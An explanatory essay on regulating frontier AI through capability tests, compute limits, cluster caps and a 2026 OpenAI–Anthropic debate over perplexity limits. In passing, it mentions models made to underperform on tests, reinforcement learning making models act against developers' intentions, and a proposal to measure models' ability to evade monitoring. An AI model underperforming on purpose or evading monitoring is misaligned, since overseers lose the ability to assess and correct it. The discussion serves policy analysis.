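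### Capability tests and indices

A law could regulate models based on what they can do instead of proxies such as training compute. In one example of a capability test from the Frontier Model Forum, novices attempt a sequence of steps in a simulated biological attack with and without access to the model. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

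Tests for dangerous abilities are the measure most closely related to the harm that the laws are meant to prevent, but they need a working model, so they come too late to make a developer protect the weights during training. They are also expensive, and somebody must first decide which of the thousands of new models to test. Heim and Koessler would use compute to make that choice. A developer that doesn't want to find a dangerous ability can test carelessly, for instance with a small token budget.

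Ordinary benchmarks are cheaper, but they stop distinguishing the best models as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, traces the history of scores on the MMLU knowledge test, from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A legal trigger at 90% would have separated GPT-4o from GPT-4.1, which differ by 1.5 points, and today it would be almost useless for identifying frontier models.

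An index of many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark because harder tests can be added. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index rises in an average year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A threshold set as a score on such an index would not need lowering as algorithms improved, because the index measures capability directly. However, the score would be available only after training. A developer could also raise it by preparing the model for the tests that count, or lower it by making the model underperform on them.

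Heim and Koessler therefore prefer to combine compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used ones.

### Treaty limits and caps on cluster speed

Some proposals for an international treaty would use compute thresholds to prohibit training instead of requiring paperwork. Their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a twentieth of that used for GPT-4, so it would prohibit new training runs as large as those for any leading model since 2023. A limit of 10^27 is twice the estimate for Grok 4 and would allow most current development.

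A cap on the speed of computing clusters makes such a limit easier to enforce. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a peak of about 10^18 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the time it needs for each limit is:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 79 years

With clusters of that size, nobody could reach 10^27 FLOP in a useful amount of time, and inspectors could count chips without trusting a developer's logs. They would still need the logs, or some other check, to enforce a limit of 10^24.

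Regulators can also spot large clusters early, because they take months to build and are visible in satellite images. Developers could get around a speed cap mainly by hiding chips, switching to 8-bit arithmetic if the cap is set at 16 bits, or linking several permitted clusters over a network. Ten linked clusters of 1,000 chips each could do 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if the connections didn't slow them down. Besides developers, a cap could also stop companies that only use models to answer customers' questions, because they may need far more than 1,000 chips.

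When a treaty prohibits training runs above a FLOP limit, larger budgets are no reason to raise the limit, since the treaty is meant to stop larger runs, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years after signing would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, somewhat more than GPT-4's total. A fixed limit would therefore gradually allow models as capable as those the treaty was written to prevent, unless its restrictions also slowed research on algorithms.

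### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure that no law uses. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

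Loss falls when a developer finds better pretraining methods, even if the FLOP total stays the same. A limit on loss therefore works much like a threshold in effective compute, except that a regulator can measure loss directly, without estimating how older methods would have performed. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, which gives some advance notice. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

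On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made perplexity part of a wider plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

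OpenAI's figures show how quickly a company could reach such a limit. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A limit that would take a year to reach at the old rate would take about seven weeks at the new one.

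Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

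| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the measure, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

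Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. FLOP totals are harder to manipulate this way, because a developer can lower an honest count only by using less computation.

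The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks models train on, and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

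To estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, Ivanov modeled the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 as a function of release date and the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity. On this estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

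Kaplan's figures suggest that the effect could be much smaller. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher with practically the same loss. That is a gain of 24 points a year, compared with the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier as a whole. A loss limit would not have slowed OpenAI on that path. The pace may have been exceptional, because reasoning models first appeared during those months. But a strict limit would give companies a strong reason to look for another such jump.

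A shared limit would also require developers to measure loss on the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the loss values. Models also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Both problems have technical solutions. Ivanov corrected for the difference in tokens and got similar results on web text, code and other material, which partly answers a complaint that OpenAI's use of code makes recent models look better than they are. Choosing where to set the limit would be harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Hooker made the same complaint about FLOP.

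Kaplan proposes tracking three things instead of setting a single limit: a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. These measures would cover much of what loss misses, but a company can't measure a model's score or its ability to evade monitoring before training it, and there is not yet an agreed standard for measuring the speed-up.

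On the same day as OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" and committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The wait begins only once the model exists, so nobody has to predict its abilities from FLOP or loss. If other companies adopted the rule, however, they would still have to agree on which models count as frontier models.
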